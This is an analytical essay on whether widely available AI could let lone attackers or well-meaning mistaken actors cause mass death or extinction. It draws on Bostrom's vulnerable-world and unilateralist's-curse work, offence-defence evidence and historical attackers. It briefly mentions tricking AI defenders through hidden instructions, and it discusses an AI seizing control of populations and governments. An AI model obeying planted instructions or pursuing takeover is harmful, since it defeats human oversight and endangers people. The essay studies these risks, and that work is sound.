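The self-interest argument is about the end of humanity, so a technology that lets one person kill a great many people doesn't refute its conclusion. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argue that an extinction scenario has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Even an unprecedented global disaster needn't kill everyone, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances.

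Forecasts of AI catastrophe often concern events much smaller than Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about the risks between 2025 and 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities, or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and Bostrom's threshold is roughly 1,200 times higher.

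One person could hardly reach that threshold by attacking places one at a time. The harm would have to spread on its own, as a contagious disease does, or as a breakdown passing from one essential system to the next might. Governments in most of the world would also have to fail to contain it.

The collapse would be permanent only if the survivors couldn't rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to restore today's institutions or technology, only enough capacity for a viable human future. Easy nukes are one way recovery could fail, because people could make the weapon again whenever they regained the technology. But in that scenario, the killing stops once too few people can still make the weapon. A capability that depended on AI would presumably have a similar limit, since AI needs working computers and electricity.

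Causing extinction is much harder still. A disease that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive. To kill everyone, it would have to reach remote islands, ships and shelters, and kill even people resistant to it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would not be easy even for an AI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he considers it possible but extremely difficult, and regards pandemics as a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. That ranking makes sense if the most important factor is whether the harm can spread by itself. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, likewise says that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out.

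*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an online reply to RAND, prompted a discussion in which one participant argued that control makes extinction easy. Whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, and an AI in control could take as long as it liked. A lone human attacker has no such control, gets only one attempt, or a few, before others respond, and is limited to a human lifetime.

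An outlier might try to gain both advantages by ordering an obedient AI to take control first and kill later. The AI would then have to overpower governments and everyone else's AI systems, which is far harder than helping someone make a weapon. Any AI that could do this may be so capable that losing control of it would also be a serious worry.

It is easy to describe a technology with which one person could kill millions, and possible to describe one with which a single person could devastate civilization. The case that one person could cause extinction is much more speculative. But an attacker might not need to cause extinction all at once. A civilization that had lost a billion people could be less able to handle a war or a second attack, though no one knows how much less.

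### Does defence keep pace?

Wide access also gives millions of potential victims the same AI as the outlier. Nearly all of them want to live, and together they have far more money, computers and expertise than any attacker. They can use AI to find weaknesses, detect attacks and develop treatments. On this view, wide access might make the world safer. Typical motives matter here because, although most people's wish to live doesn't affect what an outlier attempts, it gives them a strong reason to pay to stop it.

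To include defence in the arithmetic, let p be the yearly chance that a holder *attempts* an attack, and let q be the share of attempts that defenders stop. The expected number of successes per year is

N × p × (1 − q)

Sotos's P counts only successful attempts, so it corresponds to p × (1 − q), where p is the chance that a holder makes an attempt in a given year and q is the share of attempts that defenders stop. If a million holders each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of making an attempt, and defenders stop 99% of attempts, there will be an average of one attempt but only 0.01 successes a year. The median wait for the first success is then about 69 years, compared with eight months if defenders stop none. If access expands to 100 million holders and nothing else changes, the expected number of successes rises to one a year. Defenders would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to bring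 it back to 0.01.

More generally, wider access raises the risk unless the share of attempts that get through falls at least as fast as the number of holders rises. The reply depends mainly on whether adding well-meaning holders improves defence that quickly.

Stopping 99% of attacks is excellent if devastation takes a hundred successful ones. At 0.01 successes a year, a hundred would take 10,000 years on average, and people would presumably strengthen their defences after the first few. If one success is enough, they have no chance to learn from it. The formula also treats q as fixed, but a new method might defeat a defence completely. Everyone who learned that method could use it, so q would drop for all of them at once.

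Most of the evidence on AI and defence comes from computer security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the same AI capabilities help both attackers and defenders, and it is uncertain which side benefits more. The report says this will depend partly on choices about access to models, and it cites researchers who suggest using AI to rewrite large bodies of code to make them more secure. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and automatically fixed 61% of those planted. This is a gain for defenders, but it left 39% of the planted flaws in place.

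An attacker may need just one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. But the 2025 update notes that attackers usually have to take several steps, and each gives defenders a chance to notice them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the balance in contests where AI agents attacked rival systems while protecting their own. Defenders initially seemed to do well, but when the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it also kept the service running, they found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. They call this near-parity and conclude that an advantage for attackers isn't inevitable. However, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and both sides in these contests worked under the same constraints.

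Outside a contest, attackers can choose whom to attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents help attackers more than defenders, partly because they make it practical to attack the many obscure systems that used to require too much manual work. It proposes that defenders build their own hacking agents and find the weaknesses first.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that adopt new defences slowly. Hospitals and power companies have good reason to be slow, because a faulty defensive tool could shut down something essential, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can try again. Attackers have long lacked the capacity to exploit every weakness, so AI that does their work exposes organisations that were safe because attackers hadn't got to them. The paper also reports Andrew Lohn's view that AI will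 probably create more products to defend, and more complex ones, though it may help people design less vulnerable ones.

Cost matters too. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in what look like helpful software fixes. These attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences caught only around 62% of the attempts. According to the paper, defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, but attackers can also trick AI defenders, for instance by hiding instructions in text the defenders read.

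The outlier problem depends less on how well the average target is defended than on the worst-defended target where an attack could cause enormous harm. Self-interest doesn't guarantee that anyone will protect that target. Nielsen observes that much of safety is a public good, which markets undersupply because the people who pay for it capture only part of the benefit. A company has a reason to protect its own customers, but much less reason to pay to protect the world from a catastrophe that might start elsewhere. The well-meaning majority may therefore have more resources in total than any attacker and still leave the most dangerous target poorly defended.

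Defence looks harder in biology than in software. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei as saying that attack has an advantage because biological agents spread rapidly on their own, while defence requires detection, vaccination and treatment. A software company can send its users a fix in hours, but even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. Bostrom suggests that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear explosions.

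The most encouraging evidence about defence comes from computer security, where it is hard to see how one attack would kill billions. The best candidate for a capability that makes one person enough is biological, and parity between AI hackers and AI defenders wouldn't show that defence can keep up with a pandemic.

That could change, because how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists when it arrives. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, argues that the colour of a ball in his urn depends on which protective technologies came out before it. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Similarly, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

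Bostrom largely agrees. He says a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, and he favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and better air filtration. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with "d/acc", a programme for accelerating defensive technology proposed by the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, but thinks neither proposal explains how to make defensive technology profitable. The order of arrival matters because a defence that comes two years after the capability it is meant to stop would give everyone who has that capability two years to act.

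### Would policing make it worse?

Since threats won't deter outliers, Bostrom concludes that stabilizing a Type-1 vulnerability may require states to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

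Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system, and he declines to judge whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss this. As the commenter reads him, Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only if there were a biological black ball so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions.

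Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong government and says almost nothing about new disadvantages. He worries that improbable disasters make bad policy, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, because one can also invent extreme scenarios that favour *less* government. Bostrom himself gives an example when he warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. A permanent tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe, so relying on strong government for protection might replace one existential risk with another.

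Surveillance might even create more outliers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism helps to produce the apocalyptic residual, so the residual is not a fixed group of people. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If strict policing moves a society towards totalitarianism, it could radicalize more people, and the larger residual would then seem to justify stricter policing. Ćirković means this to add to Bostrom's proposals, not refute them.

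Totalitarianism could plausibly create would-be destroyers, but a novel isn't evidence of how many, and he gives no estimate. In the formula, oppressive policing would raise both p and q. Doubling p would cancel the benefit of policing that halved the share of attempts getting through, but not of policing that cut that share by 99%.

Ćirković also wants to shrink the residual by deradicalizing people and limiting totalitarian movements. Bostrom doubts that this would help much against Type-1 vulnerabilities, and guesses that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or thousands, he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new size and the old one, which is unlikely on that assumption.

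This reasoning applies to a technology that almost everyone can use. When so few people have the technology that there may be no outliers among them, halving the share of outliers roughly halves the risk, as in the earlier arithmetic. Ćirković's proposal therefore looks more useful before access becomes wide, and he says that even a partial reduction could buy time.

His other proposal is for researchers to map possible technologies and the connections between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments could steer away from the black balls. He thinks Bostrom treats invention as more random than it is, since engineers develop technologies in steps that others can trace. But a good map would also help attackers. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information, and the mapmakers would have Szilard's problem, because they might have to reveal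 where a line of research leads in order to persuade others to avoid it.

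## Can people who mean well cause the same failure?

Someone who is trying to do good can also cause a catastrophe if they misjudge what their action will do. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will make a large enough mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

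"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become widely known, even though nobody in the group wanted to hurt anyone.

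### How the curse works

In the model, N people can each carry out some act that would affect everybody. The act has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would benefit the world overall and negative if it would harm it overall. Nobody knows V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person acts only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. If five people judge independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84^5, or 0.58. So in a group of five people with good intentions and no bias towards action, at least one will more often than not do something that all five would oppose if they knew its true value.

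This is the at-least-one formula again, but p is now the chance of a bad enough misjudgement. The next table extends the example to worse acts and larger groups.

| True value of the act | One person | Five people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | practically certain | practically certain |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 74% | practically certain |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 25% |

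The worse an act is, the larger the error needed to make it look good, so a small group is unlikely to do something terrible by mistake. The risk becomes substantial in a large enough group, and it also grows with how much people's estimates vary. If the standard deviation of those estimates were 3 instead of 1, a group of five would have a 58% chance of carrying out an act with a value of −3, up from 0.7%.

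Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse": the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth and pays too much. If people's errors are independent, the average estimate of a large group tends to be very good, but the most optimistic estimate gets worse as the group grows. In the example above, the most optimistic of five people overestimates the value by about 1.2 on average, the most optimistic of a thousand by 3.2, and the most optimistic of a million by 4.9. A million people could therefore judge very well on average and still be harmed by one person's mistake.

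Excessive caution doesn't balance this out. If the act had a value of +1, the group would miss the opportunity only if all five people underestimated it enough to hold back, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

The exact percentages depend on the convenient assumption that errors follow a bell curve. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), shows that the risk approaches certainty as the group grows unless errors have a maximum size. If nobody could be wrong by more than 4, an act with a value of −5 would never happen, however many people could carry it out. It's hard to know how wrong the worst judgement among a million people would be, so the bottom row of the table is much less reliable than the top one.

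The curse also has real examples. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly expected they "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake.

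### Wanting to survive is not enough

In the model, the person who acts wants the same things as everyone else and is extreme only in how they judge a particular act. So a million people with access to powerful AI could be dangerous even if none of them had extreme goals.

Misjudging danger is a separate problem for the self-interest argument. Step 4 assumes that people who misuse AI will stop before they defeat their own aims, but they can do that only if they know where that point is. Even if we knew for certain that no holder would accept their own death in order to kill others, we still wouldn't know how often holders misjudge danger.

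The published model assumes that everyone is altruistic, but a footnote in the 2013 working paper also considers selfish people. Their decisions can be bad for everyone because their interests may conflict with the common good, or because they may overestimate what they stand to gain. The self-interest argument addresses the first possibility, since hardly anybody benefits from the end of humanity, but not the second.

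An extortionist might release something in one city, believing it can't spread further. A government might attack a rival because it trusts a vaccine to protect its own people, and then find that the vaccine doesn't work. Both value their survival but are overconfident about containing the harm. Someone with a delusion might sincerely believe that a terrible act will save the world. The bell curve describes that kind of error particularly poorly, because it isn't just a larger version of the mistakes everyone makes.

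The extortionist and the government are misusing AI if they use it for these attacks, because they intend serious harm, though not the harm that results. The vaccine scientist isn't misusing it, because they intend no harm, and that disaster would be an accident in Grace's classification. The curse in its pure form is therefore a danger of wide access that the self-interest argument isn't meant to cover. The problem for the argument is people who intend limited harm but cause unlimited harm.

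Fear of a catastrophe can even make someone more likely to cause one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence. If a developer thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, it has more reason to launch first the worse it expects a disaster to be. If both developers think this, the more worried one may race faster, even if its safety research is inadequate. The paper presents this result as a version of the unilateralist's curse, although in the original model of the curse there is no rivalry and the result comes from error alone. Like Bostrom's race to build superintelligence, this one is more likely to end in loss of control than in misuse.

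Mistaken people are easier to deal with than outliers in some respects, because they might change their minds if they learned a relevant fact and they have less reason to hide their plans. But a background check for violent intentions would miss them, and they may be among the most respected experts in a field. Esvelt (2018) warns in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release dangerous technical knowledge irretrievably.

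### What could lift the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where several people could each act alone for the common good. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to achieve this.

The most obvious remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. Before Esvelt and his colleagues described a method for spreading engineered genes through wild populations, they consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that it would be difficult to misuse because it works slowly, is easy to detect and can be reversed. However, Esvelt says most scientists keep their plans secret because a competitor might publish first. Sharing can also be dangerous when the information itself is hazardous, and people with the same facts may still disagree.

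The group could also vote. In the example with five people and a value of −1, a majority vote would approve the act about 3% of the time, compared with 58% when anyone can act alone. Even letting the tallest person decide for everyone would reduce the risk to 16%, because only one person's error would matter. (Bostrom and colleagues don't expect this rule to catch on.)

People could instead defer to an institution, such as the law or a professional body. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a 1975 conference at Asilomar produced guidelines. National laws work less well for global risks, because the country most optimistic about an act is the most likely to allow it. A treaty that every country must ratify has the opposite weakness, because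 the most pessimistic country can block something good.

Some remedies don't require people to communicate. A person can imagine how everyone else with the same capability would vote, and act only if they expect a majority to agree. Or they can require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. In one version of the model, where an act is as likely to be good as bad, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people are able to act, or above 1 when four are.

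A small profession can use most of these methods because its members know one another, read the same journals and care about their reputations. Millions of strangers with access to the same AI model can't meet or vote, and most will never learn that others are considering the same act. The remedies that don't require contact work only if nearly everyone adopts them. Suppose a million people could carry out an act with a value of −3, and 99.9% of them follow a rule that stops them from acting alone. There is still a 74% chance that at least one of the other 1,000 goes ahead. The people who ignore the rule are also likely to be the most overconfident, so the real chance might be higher.

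### Do rational people avoid the curse?

An online essay on game theory, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that people in the basic model naively act on their first impression without considering what it means that nobody else has acted. For example, 15 researchers might decide separately whether to write a risky paper, each with an impression that is right 75% of the time. A researcher's choice matters only if none of the others writes the paper. If the other 14 follow their own impressions and none of them writes it, they all think the paper is a bad idea, so the researcher should not write it either.

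But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent regardless of their impression, and no one can learn anything from the silence. The solution is for each researcher to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. The rate should be about 15% if writing a harmful paper is as bad as failing to write a useful one, and both kinds of paper are equally common.

Under those assumptions, a group of 15 naive researchers would produce a harmful paper 99% of the time, and a group of 15 rational ones 43% of the time. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100% for naive researchers but levels off at about 42% for rational ones. A majority vote among the 15 would approve a harmful paper less than 2% of the time. Rationality therefore stops the risk from growing with the size of the group, but it reduces the risk much less than talking to one another and voting would.

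The result is more reassuring when a mistake would be catastrophic. A rational person whose impressions are right 75% of the time wouldn't act on an impression if they needed to be 99% sure. To risk a catastrophe, they would have to overrate either the benefits or their own judgement. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites evidence that companies bidding in US government auctions allow for the winner's curse. But those companies face a familiar kind of decision with money at stake. There is much less reason to expect the least careful of millions of people to make the same allowance when facing something new.

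### Have lone actors done more good than harm?

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that the principle of conformity would obstruct progress. He lists people who did much good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He thinks another reason to conform would usually do harm, because society already discourages such people through peer pressure, loyalty and punishment.

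Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it isn't at all clear that following their principle throughout history would have made the world better, since mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as important progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them, so he would have lost an imagined vote among them. They suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. In the working paper, they also admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing.

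The paper offers several explanations. We may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky. The working paper compares the whole history of science to one large bet that turned out well, even if it was unwise given what people knew at the time. If luck is the explanation, people should adopt the principle now. If the explanation is excessive deference, and people are still too deferential, adopting the principle could make things worse.

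A reader replying to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", and that technology has now reached that point. Another reader answers that people in every age could have said the same. But the historical examples are weaker evidence about catastrophic capabilities, because their failures would have been fixable. If Galileo had been wrong about the Sun, other astronomers would have corrected him. Society can accept many failures like that for the sake of a few great successes, but not if a single failure might kill billions. History also can't include an example of a lone act that ended humanity, because no one would have survived to record it.

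Hornbein makes an exception for subjects such as weapons technology, where he accepts that people should be especially careful. He thinks their dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". Rotblat and the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* do not fit that view easily, because they knew they were dealing with a weapon and acted for what they saw as the common good. The magazine's staff worked out the secret mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979. They believed that the benefit of public scrutiny of nuclear policy outweighed the harm of helping more countries get the bomb.

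Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often manages the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising drug doesn't need to worry much about being too optimistic, because later trials are meant to catch side effects. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, since the market eliminates the bad ones. Countries exchange information and estimates when they negotiate over shared problems.

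Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these protections are missing, as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three. With extreme risks there is little past experience to learn from, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which corresponds to a large standard deviation of errors in the original model. The best way to reconcile the curse with the historical record seems to be that letting people act alone is usually safe because someone can stop or repair the damage, and the danger comes from the few acts whose damage no one can stop or repair.

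### Two discoverers, or thousands

Restraint is easier when only a few people have to exercise it, as a recent decision about cryptography shows. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. Neither company mentions the unilateralist's curse, so treating the episode as an example of it is an interpretation.

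A well-meaning researcher could have reasons to publish the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. They also cite Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The researcher might conclude that only full publication would get everyone to replace the vulnerable systems quickly.

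That could be a serious mistake. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), American and British authorities had aimed to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, and the US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The newer standards don't share the weaknesses, so each month the weaknesses stay secret gives organisations more time to switch.

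The companies shared information and consulted an institution, two of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. They could do this because there were two of them, both large American companies with lawyers, reputations and contacts in the same government. Their restraint is weak evidence of what an individual would have done. Other people may also have found the weaknesses without announcing it.

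With thousands of discoverers, at least one would probably publish. Suppose each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding that publication was for the best. The chance that at least one would publish is 0.2% with two discoverers and 95% with 3,000. The discoverers would live under different governments, and many wouldn't know that the others existed. AI could quickly create thousands of discoverers if a model able to find the weaknesses became widely available. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

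The right decision about whether to publish might also change. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the value of secrecy depends on who else could find or use the information. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they may discover it anyway, and publishing helps defenders. But publishing even fairly easy discoveries can help attackers who are numerous and unskilled, because they might not have made those discoveries themselves. Secrecy can also do harm. Researchers once withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin that they believed no existing antitoxin could neutralize, which limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted that belief.

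If thousands of people already knew how to exploit the cryptographic weaknesses, some of them would probably be criminals or spies, and warning everyone might be the best remaining option. The warning would do some good, because the replacement standards already exist. If nobody had a defence ready against a dangerous capability, publishing it would give it to more people without giving potential victims any way to protect themselves.

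## How rare are people willing to cause mass death?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would destroy humanity if they could. Such people have good reason to hide, and no one can observe what they would do with a capability nobody has ever had. The evidence comes from a few notorious cases, airline pilots who crashed on purpose, surveys, and the fact that hardly anyone seems to have tried.

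Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that with about eight billion people in the world, a fair number of whom suffer from mental illness or the effects of trauma, "at least a handful" will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems.

Humanity is large enough that a handful of people willing to cause mass death probably exist, but that doesn't make it likely that one of them has any particular capability. If there are five among eight billion people, they make up one in 1.6 billion. If a million people chosen at random had the capability, the chance that they included at least one of the five would be about 0.06%. With a billion people, it would be about 49%. (The holders may not be a random sample, since someone who wants to destroy the world has a reason to seek out the means.) The reply to the self-interest argument therefore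 depends on the base rate, and it matters a great deal whether that rate is closer to one in a billion or one in a million.

### Wanting to die and wanting everyone to die

In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines a world where every citizen has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. To cause extinction on purpose, a person would have to be both suicidal, in that they don't value surviving the catastrophe, and "omnicidal", in that they want everyone else to die. Few people are both. A suicide bomber usually dies for a group that he expects to live on, and most terrorists want to change the world, so they need it to survive. In a shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity.

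Torres identifies five types of agents who might cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent AI, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who have a private grievance. Torres expects rogue states to avoid causing extinction for the same reason most terrorists would.

Torres thinks idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous type. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people and then themselves. Their homemade bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres believes they would have pressed a doomsday button, but that is a guess, and people who hate their school don't always hate humanity. Torres also describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who drove an armoured bulldozer through his town in 2004 after a long dispute with the authorities. He had stopped caring about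 his own life, and he shot himself after destroying one building after another, but some residents said he had gone out of his way not to injure anyone.

Religious groups show the same separation between being willing to die and wanting others to die. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft would collect them, but they didn't attack outsiders. Other groups have looked forward to the slaughter of unbelievers while expecting to be saved themselves. Torres found no notable group that had both tendencies, although nothing about religious belief rules that out.

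A moral theory could produce Torres's combination. Strong negative utilitarianism holds that only reducing suffering matters, and since only living beings suffer, the theory seems to recommend painlessly ending all life. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman hadn't seen any violent group adopt this view as its platform. In 2025, a man with related beliefs set off an ordinary bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. He was willing to die for the idea that people should stop existing, which is about as close to Torres's combination as any recent case.

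In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres separates the aims of people willing to cause mass death from their motives. There are four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. A person's motive does little to determine which of these they pursue. One radical environmentalist might want every human dead for the sake of other species, while another would be satisfied if the survivors went back to hunting and gathering.

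Many people who want mass death therefore don't want extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. A group like that would be extraordinarily dangerous if it had the means, but its members wanted to survive on a habitable planet and thought they would be better off after killing nearly everyone else.

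Researchers can also mistake rhetoric for intention. *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* criticizes the assumption that apocalyptic beliefs always override a group's other goals, and recommends using the apocalyptic label far more cautiously or dropping it. A leader may talk about the end of the world to attract recruits or to keep followers from leaving. Counting every group with an apocalyptic creed as willing to cause extinction will therefore greatly overestimate the number that are.

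### Aum Shinrikyo, Kaczynski and Ivins

Three cases often come up in discussions of extreme attackers, but none clearly involves someone who wanted to kill all of humanity, including themselves.

| | What they wanted | What they could do | Indifferent to survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | An apocalyptic war that would purify the world | Release a nerve agent in Tokyo; its early biological attack failed | No, followers expected to live through it |
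| Ted Kaczynski | The end of industrial civilization | Send home-made bombs, which killed three people | Apparently not, since he evaded arrest for over 17 years |
| Bruce Ivins, if investigators were right | Probably to revive support for his vaccine research | Send anthrax by post, which killed five people | Apparently not when he sent the letters |

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to having both the will and the resources for mass killing. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum had already decided that only some people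 could be saved and that mass destruction was needed to punish the rest. In 1990 its members released botulism in Tokyo to punish voters for rejecting them, but the attack failed. Five years later they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. That attack killed 12 people, and an estimated 6,000 sought medical attention, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.

Torres reports that Aum expected people with "great karma" and people under its own protection to survive. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they hoped to help rebuild the world and hold power in Japan, not to annihilate humanity. This makes Aum weak evidence that outliers exist, but it still counts against the self-interest argument. Its members wanted to live and believed they would, but that belief would not have protected anyone else if they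 had succeeded in starting a world war.

Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, sent or planted bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. Torres says Kaczynski wanted to dismantle technological civilization, not to kill himself or all humans, and would probably have pressed a button to do it. Dismantling it would have caused mass death, because billions of people depend on industrial farming and medicine. Someone can accept those deaths as a side effect without wanting them, so a search for people who express hatred of humanity might miss someone like Kaczynski.

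Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The Justice Department concluded that he alone had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people and made 17 others ill in 2001. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. The letters included warnings to their recipients, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Investigators thought Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine programme and wanted to make it seem necessary again.

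If the investigators were right, the Ivins case shows that a trusted expert with legal access to a dangerous agent can use it to kill, but not that such an expert would try to kill millions. His apparent motive was a very ordinary one for murder.

We can't estimate a rate from three cases, because nobody knows how many people and groups had similar abilities and did nothing. People also remember these cases because they were so unusual. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may be a biased sample, since a successful one might look quite different. They conclude that such groups' ambitions have so far greatly exceeded their capabilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

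### Airline pilots who crashed on purpose

The share of people willing to cause mass death is easier to estimate from a large group whose members can all kill many others at will and whose crimes would be hard to miss. Airline pilots fit fairly well. A pilot can kill more than a hundred people on almost any working day, but would almost certainly die too.

Kenedi and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, searched medical databases, aviation records and news reports up to April 2015. They found six cases since 1982 in which an airline pilot apparently crashed a passenger aircraft on purpose, killing 572 people in all. They label three of these "probable". In the most recent case, in March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot flew his plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing 150.

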